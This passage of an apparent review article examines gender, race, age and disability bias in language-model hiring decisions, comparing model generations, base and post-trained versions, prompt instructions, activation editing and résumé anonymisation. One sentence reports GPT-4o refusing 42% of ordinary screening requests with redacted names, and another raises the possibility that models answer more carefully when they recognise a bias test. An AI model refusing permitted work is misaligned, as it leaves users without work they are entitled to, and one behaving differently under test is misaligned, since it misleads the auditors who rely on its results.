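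The segregation did not reduce the models' expected number of successes, because every candidate succeeds 90% of the time and any way of filling the 40 jobs produces 36 successes on average. A model told only to maximise successes has no reason to spread the jobs around. Sticking with a group that has done well is a sensible policy for that goal, but it harms the groups that end up as janitors.

Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the groups actually differed, with success rates from 75% to 90% depending on the type of job. Asked afterwards which group was best at each type, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four groups. But even a model that had tried every group equally would have seen only two or three hires per group in each type of job, far too few to tell 90% from 85%.

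Models that did better on BBQ tended to segregate the invented groups more. This doesn't show that doing well on BBQ causes segregation, because newer models are better at both answering benchmark questions and acting on feedback. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, segregated less than an eighth as much as Claude Sonnet 4, or about as much as random assignment would. It may have looked fair only because the results of its hires had little effect on its later choices.

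The effect weakened when the model had more information about each person. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced segregation by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Real résumés contain far more relevant information. Employers also learn slowly, if at all, whether a hire worked out, and most screening tools don't get that feedback. The experiment is therefore a better guide to an agent that remembers past hires than to a model that reads each application afresh. In the experiment, a plain instruction to be fair helped only sometimes. Adding diversity to the stated goal worked much better, reducing segregation below the level of random assignment for nearly all the models.

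### Do associations predict decisions?

Roy and colleagues object that links between groups and occupations may never affect a decision. Bai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of discrimination were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1.

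That is a substantial link, but the design may exaggerate it. If a model has just written "boy" after physics and engineering, that answer is still in its context when it advises two students, and it may continue in the same way. The averages from separate runs in the 2024 preprint avoid this problem. The table shows five of GPT-4's 21 pairs of scores.

| Stereotype | Word association (neutral is 0) | Decisions (neutral is 0.5) |
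|---|---|---|
| Gender and science | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| The words "black" and "white" | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Skin tone | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Race and weapons | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Black names | 0.00 | 0.84 |

GPT-4's word associations showed the maximum possible bias for skin tone, but its matching decisions showed no clear bias. For Black names, it showed strong bias in the decisions despite little bias in the associations. Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between the two measures is close to zero. Some of the mismatch may arise because the word list for Black names measured pleasantness while the decisions concerned job status. But an auditor who used GPT-4's word associations to choose which decisions to check would have skipped the hiring task, where the bias was among the strongest.

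Törnberg's results for names show the same split in newer models. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, but all 19 rated them as more hireable, so predicting the hiring ratings from the self-discipline ratings would have given the wrong direction.

Associations do seem to predict what models write. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan had four models list the characteristics of 87 social categories, and the lists predicted how the models portrayed those groups in stories. But writing a story is much more like listing characteristics than choosing between two applicants is. Results also differ between tests of writing and standard benchmarks. Newer models generally do better than older ones on BBQ, but *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared characters invented by 12 models and found that GPT-5 was among the most biased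 and GPT-4o was the least biased.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their decision tasks mirror the word lists, which limits how far the link applies to real decisions. They recommend using the word test as a first step, to show where to look. They don't think a score of zero should be the goal, because a model that had learned nothing about stereotypes couldn't detect one in a job advertisement. They also suggest that a test predicts decisions better the more closely it resembles them. For hiring, the closest match is a paired audit that uses the employer's own prompt and the kind of résumés the employer receives.

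## Older and newer models, before and after fine-tuning

A paired audit tests one version of one model, and developers replace their models every few months. Models from 2023 may have favoured White and male candidates while their successors favour Black and female ones. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, but a difference between two releases doesn't prove it, because developers also change the pretraining text, model size and much else at the same time.

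### Fourteen models by release date

Gao and colleagues, whose comparison covers the widest range of model dates, asked 14 models the same yes-or-no hiring question. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones, and men 1.92 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured White or male names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and 10 of the 12 with gender results favoured female names. These counts fall to seven and nine under a stricter significance threshold that corrects for the number of models tested.

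The table shows seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points. Asterisks mark gaps that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
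| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

OpenAI's models fit the idea that post-training first overcorrected and later settled near neutral. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, the race gap goes from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, and the gender gap from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11. OpenAI's fourth model in the audit, GPT-oss-120b from August 2025, has no significant race gap and favours women by 0.68 points. Other companies' models fit this pattern less well. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is the newest model in the audit and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The gender gaps shrink somewhat, since all four models from 2026 are within 0.7 points of zero.

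GPT-5.4-mini still accepted one candidate and rejected the other in 7.4% of the Black–White pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did. But these decisions split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black one. The differences may be random, or opposite preferences in different jobs may cancel out.

Gao and colleagues point out that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, and suggest that one change in post-training produced both preferences. But the correlation across the 13 models with both results is about 0.3, and it falls to almost zero (about −0.07) without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no clear racial preference, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women.

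The audit's main weakness is that it tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so any quirk of that model could be mistaken for a trait of 2023 models in general. It accepted 91% of candidates, more than any other model. Most of the later models are small or cheap versions, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so the results may not hold for the way people use the leading models. The audit used one prompt and only entry-level jobs in the United States. Gao and colleagues do not explain why GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test under the same prompt.

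Other experiments show that the direction of bias in recent models doesn't depend on Gao and colleagues' prompt or on American jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five scored women higher, although the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was not significant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers six models and three tasks, including hiring. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group.

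The evidence supports the claim that most of today's models lean slightly towards women and Black candidates in hiring decisions, but it doesn't show that models in general leaned the other way in 2023. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) describes tests of Claude 2, which Anthropic released that year. Claude 2 already favoured women and most non-White groups in hypothetical decisions about people, and it disfavoured people over 60. Gaebler and colleagues tested Claude 2 and another 2023 model, Claude Instant, on their first set of teaching applications, where models generally rated women and minority applicants higher. Even GPT-3.5 favoured women in that experiment and in An and colleagues' much larger one.

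### Comparing a model with its own base version

Suppose *g*(*P*, *T*) is the gap produced by a model with pretraining *P* and post-training *T*. The difference between an old release and a new one has two parts:

*g*(*P*₂, *T*₂) − *g*(*P*₁, *T*₁) = [*g*(*P*₂, *T*₂) − *g*(*P*₂, *T*₁)] + [*g*(*P*₂, *T*₁) − *g*(*P*₁, *T*₁)]

When a model is compared before and after fine-tuning, only post-training differs. When older and newer base models are compared, the differences are in pretraining, size and design. An audit of finished models measures the combined effect of all these factors and can't separate them. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.4-mini differ in all these ways, so comparing their gaps can't show whether a change came from OpenAI's guidelines for raters or from its pretraining text.

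Some developers publish both an assistant and the base model it was made from. A researcher can give both the same candidates and calculate the change in the gap, *g*(*P*, *T*) − *g*(*P*, 0), where 0 means no post-training. The two models share their pretraining text, size and design, so any change must come from post-training or from how each handles the prompt. This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between an older model and a newer one.

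This comparison can show what post-training does to a model from 2025, but not whether developers post-trained models differently in 2023. Finding that out would take the same comparison on models from both periods, and the hiring studies that include base models use none from before 2024.

### Ten pairs in the 29-model study

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 20 post-trained models and nine base models. The nine include the base versions of ten of the post-trained models, two of which share the same base. These ten pairs come from the Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) families.

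The researchers used American labour statistics to generate 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, with known amounts of education, experience and skill. They made eight versions of each candidate by stating a gender, a race (Black or White) and whether the person reported a disability. Each model then chose between two different candidates 70,800 times. Since the candidates in a pair differed in qualifications as well as identity, the researchers estimated the weight of each characteristic with a regression:

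log[P(choose *i*)/P(choose *j*)] = Σ *β* × (difference between *i* and *j*)

The sum covers gender, race, disability and each qualification, and accounts for the order of the two résumés. A positive *β* for "female" means that the model favors a woman over an equally qualified man.

For base models, *β* was 0.0255 for women, 0.0187 for Black candidates and −0.0345 for disabled candidates. Post-training added 0.1008, 0.0773 and −0.0526. Wang and colleagues report these changes as increases of 396%, 413% and 152%, which are large because the starting values were close to zero. When two candidates differ only in one of these characteristics, the chance of choosing the candidate who has it is 1/(1 + e^−*β*), shown as a percentage in the table below. The last two columns divide each *β* by the same models' value for a year of work experience.

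| Candidate, against an otherwise equal rival | Chosen by base models | Chosen after post-training | Worth in experience, base | Worth in experience, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black, against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled, against not disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |
| One more year of experience | 52.3% | 59.9% | 12 months | 12 months |

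Post-training raised a woman's chance against an equally qualified man by 2.5 percentage points and a Black candidate's chance against a White one by 1.9 points. It lowered a disabled candidate's chance by 1.3 points.

The percentages are hard to interpret because post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352% (bottom row of the table). Base models chose almost at random, probably because they continue text and don't reliably answer questions, and a model that answers at random seems unbiased whatever associations it has. If a post-trained model picked at random four times out of five and otherwise kept its preference for women, it would choose the woman 50.6% of the time, the same as base models. Much of the fivefold increase in that preference could therefore come from models learning to do the task.

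Dividing by the value of experience partly corrects for this, on the assumption that randomness dilutes every effect equally. The advantages of women and Black candidates still grow, but by about a fifth instead of fivefold, and the disability penalty shrinks. The directions are the same after dividing by the value of education, grades or skills, because the uncorrected advantages grew by 396% and 413%, more than the value of any qualification, and the uncorrected disability penalty grew by 152%, less than any. So there is fair evidence that post-training taught these models some extra preference for women and Black candidates. It is doubtful that it taught them to penalise disability, although a disabled applicant does face worse odds from the finished model than from its base version.

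### Where the added preference appears

Post-training added a smaller bonus for women when the fictitious candidates had no work experience. This also hid their skills, because the résumés described skills only under past jobs. The post-trained models in the ten pairs would choose a woman over an equal man about 53.7% of the time when both had experience, and about 52.0% when neither did. For disabled candidates, the chance falls from 47.8% to 45.7%. Wang and colleagues compare the drop to employers who fill in missing information with low expectations of a group. The base models showed no clear sign of this pattern.

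The preference for women also grew with an occupation's wage after post-training, though it did not clearly depend on wage in base models. In the post-trained models, a woman's chance of being chosen over an equal man was about 1.8 percentage points higher in an occupation one standard deviation above the average wage than in one the same distance below. This fits Cruz and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o scored women higher for chief financial officer and lower for truck driving.

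Base models favoured women more in occupations where more women work, and post-training didn't significantly change the strength of that relationship. It mainly increased the overall preference for women. A post-trained model can therefore prefer women in general and still match people to occupations by gender.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on examples, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. If half of the base model's workers were women, the last increase would bring the share to about 76%. Even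 so, carpenters and mechanics were still almost always men, and secretaries and nurses were still mostly women.

The base model can't follow instructions, so it received a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The later versions all received the same prompt, but their margins of error overlap widely, so the steady rise from 2.31 to 3.14 is less certain than it looks.

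Wang and colleagues also compared their results with a review of 169 field experiments on human employers. Employers responded to Black applicants 32% less often than to White ones, whereas post-trained models chose Black candidates 9% more often. Employers responded to disabled applicants 41% less often, and the models chose them 6% less often. Employers responded to women 4% more often, and the models chose them 13% more often. The difference in direction for race is informative, but the sizes of the effects are not really comparable, because the models had to choose one of two people, whereas an employer can call both or neither.

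### Smaller changes when names are the cue

The candidates in the 29-model study declared their race, gender and disability status in a block near the top of the résumé, which few real applicants do. In the tests of Claude 2, racial preferences were larger when the prompt stated race than when it only gave a name, so explicit labels may exaggerate the effect.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer and released in 2025 or later, on short profiles for 76 graduate occupations. In each prompt, a model chose between two applicants. The researchers changed one applicant's name to signal race and gender and the graduation year to signal age, then measured how often the model chose that applicant.

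| Characteristic | Effect in base models | Change after post-training | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name | −0.3 points | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Female name | +2.0 points | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Older applicant | −2.1 points | −3.6 | −5.7 |

The female advantage grew with post-training by 55% in this study and by 396% in the 29-model study. The percentages differ mainly because the base models in the 29-model study favoured women less to begin with. The post-trained models in both studies favoured women by about three points.

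The average change for race comes almost entirely from two models. The base versions of Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 chose Black-named applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White-named ones. After post-training, Gemma chose them 0.2 points less often and Granite 1.0 point more often. Across the other eight models, the average change was close to zero. The average change for women falls to 0.5 points without Nvidia's Nemotron, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

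Granite 4's base version also suggests that randomness doesn't hide every bias equally. Names strongly affected its judgments, even though qualifications had almost no effect. Among younger applicants, the penalty was about 2 points for Black men and 12 points for Black women. A base model may simply favor common names over rare ones, as the embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment seemed to.

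Gao and colleagues' explanation for the change since 2023 starts from a preference for White and male candidates in the pretraining text. If pretraining generally produced such a preference, base models should show it. None of the ten base models favoured men, and only three significantly favoured White names, one of them by about a point. The pooled base models in the 29-model study slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Post-training may have corrected a pro-White bias in some models, but GPT-3.5-turbo's preferences still need a separate explanation.

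The penalty for older applicants shifted more consistently, growing in eight of the ten models. Post-trained models' choices were also much more alike, largely because they gave more weight to qualifications. As a result, the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, so someone rejected by one employer's model would have less chance of being accepted by another's. That share averaged 20.1% among applicants over 45, compared with 14.5% among those under 35.

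### Human ratings and instructions to be fair

Post-training has several parts, and comparing a base model with the finished one doesn't show which part caused a change. The most direct evidence on human ratings comes from an Anthropic experiment that varied only how long the model trained on them. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models would say a law professor should admit a student to a popular class, changing only the student's race. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was tested after 50 training steps and at intervals up to 1,000.

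When the prompt didn't mention fairness, the model discriminated less against Black students as training went on, but it never treated them equally. The researchers also tested a prompt with an added instruction that the decision should in no way depend on race or gender. With that instruction, the model was still 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical White one after 50 training steps. It treated the two equally at around 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit the Black student.

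This overcorrection occurred within a single training run, with the same pretraining and the same set of human ratings throughout. More training on the ratings made the model respond more strongly to a request for fairness, which suggests that ratings and instructions work together. The model overshot the instruction, which asked for equal treatment. The hiring prompt in Gao and colleagues' audit contained no such request, so this mechanism can explain their results only if later training made models behave as if someone had asked them to be fair. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to revise its answers according to written principles, could have that effect, but the law-school experiment did not test it.

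Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred answers, also reduced stereotypes in OpenAI's models. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed real ChatGPT requests under different user names and had another model judge whether differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, the user asked only "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes in genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that the answer was 11. Across four models, stereotyping on the selected tasks was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning.

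The same study offers some evidence that newer models stereotype less. GPT-3.5-turbo's rating for harmful gender stereotypes was above 2% when users asked for a story, while every later model stayed below 1% on every task. However, these ratings measure differences in how ChatGPT treats its users, so they don't show which job candidates it would choose.

In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, however, more training on human ratings had no clear effect on how closely the model's choice of "his" or "her" followed the real gender balance of an occupation. Olmo 3's stories and the 29-model study show the same thing in newer models. One explanation may be that raters mark down openly prejudiced answers but have no reason to object to an individual story about a male carpenter.

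### Examples, synthetic data and filtering

Fine-tuning on written examples could affect bias as much as training on ratings. Bone and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, and nearly all the change in bias came at this stage. The penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points and then hardly changed. The preference for Black names fell from 2.0 points to a gap no larger than chance, while the preference for women stayed at 2.6. This is only one model, but its race result runs against the average, so written examples don't always push a model towards minority candidates.

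Olmo's training examples are public, so researchers can search them for the cause. Wang and colleagues examined about 110,000 safety examples, which teach the model how to handle harmful or sensitive requests. Gender came up in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. Among examples that argued for a group's equality, disability was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race. The researchers suggest that models learned to favour the groups whose equality the examples defended most often.

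They also changed one label on a candidate, such as "male" to "female", and measured how far the change pushed the larger Olmo 3 model's internal activity towards choosing that person. At the final stage of processing, post-training had made the labels "female" and "Black" more favourable and the disability label less favourable. That matches the order in the examples, but with only three groups, many other differences between them would match it too.

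Ganguli and colleagues had made a similar guess three years earlier. Their model relied less on stereotypes about gender, race and sexual orientation than on those about age, disability and several other traits. They thought this might be because people who deliberately provoke models during training tend to try gender and race first. Bone and colleagues also found the most consistent harm for age. It is therefore plausible that post-training helps the groups that appear most often in its data. A simple test would be to add examples about disability or age and retrain the model.

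Word counts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples do little to explain why it wrote about more women after fine-tuning. Gadhia and colleagues found that female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in those examples, and that most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A model that copied those proportions would have written about more men.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, is a plausible cause of overcorrection, but none of these experiments varied the amount of it, so its effect is unknown. Ganguli and colleagues suggested training a model on answers it had given under a fairness instruction, with the instruction removed. If those answers overcorrected, the model would learn to overcorrect even without the instruction. The same could happen by accident when developers train on the output of an older assistant. Text from assistants may also have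 reached the pretraining data of recent base models, which would make them a less clean baseline for measuring the effects of fine-tuning.

Developers also filter the text used in pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 small models trained on different selections of text. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence with the stereotype replaced. For example, one pair of sentences called Italians either lazy or diligent. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on one of their two benchmarks by 3.7 points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to neutral, but it raised the race score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other.

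Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Across ten models trained on identical text from different random starting points, the overall score on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. These filters also select for quality rather than the absence of stereotypes, so the results don't rule out an effect from filtering aimed at prejudice.

### Changes in answers and in associations

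Yahia and colleagues' main result seems to contradict the idea that post-training changes bias. They followed several models through more than 780 saved versions. The smallest Olmo 2 model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language. Its overall preference then stayed roughly level to the end of post-training. The model tended to prefer pairs of words that occurred together unusually often in the pretraining text.

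In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), post-training likewise raised the expertise scores for people in general but hardly changed the ranking of the demographic groups. In Gemma 2, however, scores for White people fell after post-training.

These findings are compatible with a change in hiring decisions, because Yahia and colleagues compare the probabilities of two sentences, while a hiring audit records the model's choice. Post-training can change how a model weighs an applicant's identity in a decision without removing the word associations it learned. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's word associations were almost unrelated to its decisions.

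Salary advice shows most clearly that bias towards men has not simply reversed. Born and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini all recommended higher salaries for men. Gao and colleagues tested the same three models on hiring and found that none favoured men and that Llama significantly favoured women. Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar split in models from 2023 and early 2024, so newer releases have not eliminated it.

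Racial bias hasn't simply reversed in newer models either. An and colleagues reported a penalty for Black men in most of the five models they tested, including ones from 2024. In the 29-model study, however, Black candidates had an advantage that was about the same for men and women. All 19 models in Törnberg's experiment, some of them from 2025, rated people with Black names as more hireable but writers of African American English as less hireable.

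Gerszberg and colleagues suggested that models are less cautious about pay than about hiring. If so, post-training may have changed their hiring decisions more than their salary figures. Checking this would require salary figures from base models, which none of these experiments collected. Without them, it is unclear whether post-training narrowed a larger pay gap in favor of men or left the gap from pretraining unchanged.

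## Attempts to remove the bias

An employer who finds a gap between groups in a trained model's judgements can add an instruction to the prompt, hide the candidates' identities or change how the model compares them. Someone with access to the model's internals can also edit its internal activity or train it further. Any of these changes might shrink the gap but make the judgements worse. For example, a model that rejected every candidate would treat all groups alike, so tests of a correction have to measure the quality of the decisions as well as the gap.

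### Telling the model to be fair

Early attempts to reduce bias with instructions had encouraging results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a 2023 Anthropic study, used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as job offers, loans and visas, in which a yes always favoured the person concerned. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts for Claude 2, then converted its probability of answering yes, *p*, to log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A group's discrimination score is its log-odds minus those of a comparison group, such as men. A score of 0 means no discrimination, and a group with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance of a yes where the comparison group had a 50% chance.

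The researchers then added sentences to the prompt. Two additions worked especially well. In one, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In the other, they told it that the demographic details were there because of a technical quirk and asked it to imagine a profile without them. With these additions the average score was about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

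That is an awkward measure of quality, though, because race and gender had influenced the original answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 of the scenarios and used a better measure, comparing each answer with the one the model gave when the scenario left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance from these blind answers, in log-odds.

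| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the average gaps between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. One reason is that an instruction can shift the answers for all groups together, as when Qwen became more likely to say yes to people of any group. Some preferences also reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know.

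Distances in log-odds can exaggerate the practical effect, since a move from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 to the log-odds but the answer is still yes. Even so, an auditor who looked only at group averages would have judged these instructions partly successful.

Prompting has also done little to reduce bias in most résumé tests. In the Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, researchers told five models to disregard the candidate's name and not to infer gender from it. The preference for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but grew in Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers found no meaningful reduction overall. The Bocconi researchers' request for gender neutrality also changed very little. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither a diversity statement nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias, and that asking for reasons cut hiring rates by up to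 40%.

### What changes when the prompt names a company

Karvonen and Marks found that an anti-bias instruction can appear to work in a short prompt but fail in a more detailed one. They used 111 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and put one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

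Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. In leading commercial models, asking for brief reasoning removed the gap that Meta's company description had produced, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%.

The gaps remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks edited the company description taken from Meta's careers page. They deleted phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minority candidates. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

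Strictness explains part of it. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, so many more of them were near the borderline. If an identity cue shifts the log-odds of acceptance by a small amount *δ*, the acceptance rate changes by roughly:

change = *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*

The expected gap is 0.11*δ* at an acceptance rate of 87% and 0.24*δ* at 40%, so the same underlying preference would produce a gap about twice as large at the lower rate. The measured gap grew more than fivefold. Some of the remaining increase could come from models recognising the bare prompt as a bias test and answering more carefully, but the experiment can't confirm that.

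Even the realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so a real screening prompt could produce a different gap. Employers should therefore test an instruction in the exact prompt they will use, and test it again whenever that prompt changes.

### Changing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Shifting the activations along a gender direction, for example, makes the model process the text as more male or more female.

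To find the gender direction in a layer, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on Anthropic's invented scenarios, averaged the activations for men and for women, and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number by its usual spread and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction *u*. Multiplying an activation *v* by *u*, entry by entry, and adding up gives *v*·*u*, its position along the direction. Let *b* be the midpoint between the men's and women's average positions. The edit is then:

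*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the men's average position is 4 and the women's is 2, so that the midpoint, *b*, is 3. The edit moves a résumé at 4.3 down by 1.3 and one at 1.8 up by 1.2, so both end at 3. The researchers made this edit for race and gender in every layer and at every position in the text. They used the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

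The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced gaps caused by college affiliations, even though the researchers had used names to find the race and gender directions. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, was less successful. It roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly on new prompts.

Karvonen and Marks checked for damage by giving the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also recorded the share of candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting.

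| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates 12 points apart, and both end up somewhere between their old rates, the average moves by at most 6 points. This model's average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made it more lenient. MMLU doesn't measure whether the extra candidates deserved their interviews.

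The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules it out for employers who use a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Race and gender may not be the only directions that matter. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, from August 2026, describes a direction for expertise, and pushing activations along it changed hiring rates in every model tested. Demographic groups differed along this direction even where the hiring decisions did not directly show a difference. A model that passes an audit may therefore still have internal differences between groups that could affect its decisions under another prompt.

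Further training changes the model permanently, so nobody has to edit each request. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) describes fine-tuning several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to reduce bias about professions. The researchers chose their training settings by KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

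In a simple case, *p* is the desired share of each gender in an occupation and *q* is the share the model produces. If 10% of the electricians a model produces are women, the divergence is 0.51 when the target is an equal split. It is zero when the target is a workforce with 10% women, so the model needs no correction. The developer has to choose the target before training starts. Developers could also learn little about a model's hiring decisions from whether it matches the target, since its word associations are a poor guide to how it judges candidates.

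### Deleting names and pronouns

In the Japanese study, a privacy filter replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder, and nearly all of the preference for women disappeared. This was more or less inevitable, because the male and female versions of each résumé were identical without the name. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with redacted names, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

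Real résumés from men and women differ in more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the differences that remain after anonymisation. They wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions with different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A version might mention Tamil and temple food distribution, or building custom PCs. They deliberately chose stereotypical details and kept the professional content the same.

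Models could identify the intended gender and ethnicity almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but it needed several clues to identify gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for guessing gender was 0.47 with only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

Across 18 models, résumés whose details suggested a Chinese man ranked highest most often, while those suggesting Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. When models scored each résumé separately, the male versions scored higher than the female ones in all four ethnic groups. Most of the recent audits that use names have found that models favor women instead. Deleting names might therefore remove a small advantage for women and leave a disadvantage that comes from their hobbies.

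A robotics club may tell an employer something useful about an engineer, so the model could be judging the hobby rather than the gender. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing only the language listed on the résumé. None of the jobs explicitly required a particular language, yet all four models they tested chose the version with the Chinese-associated language most often.

Writing style can reveal gender too, especially if a model wrote the résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with German résumés that models wrote from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names. The researchers then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple program still classified the gender correctly for 83% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 88% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

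The most useful clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which appeared more in résumés written for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent for men. The program could barely tell German names from Turkish ones. Applicants can avoid this leak by leaving their name out when they ask a model to write a résumé. For employers, the cue is only a risk, because Leininger and colleagues did not test whether any screener used it.

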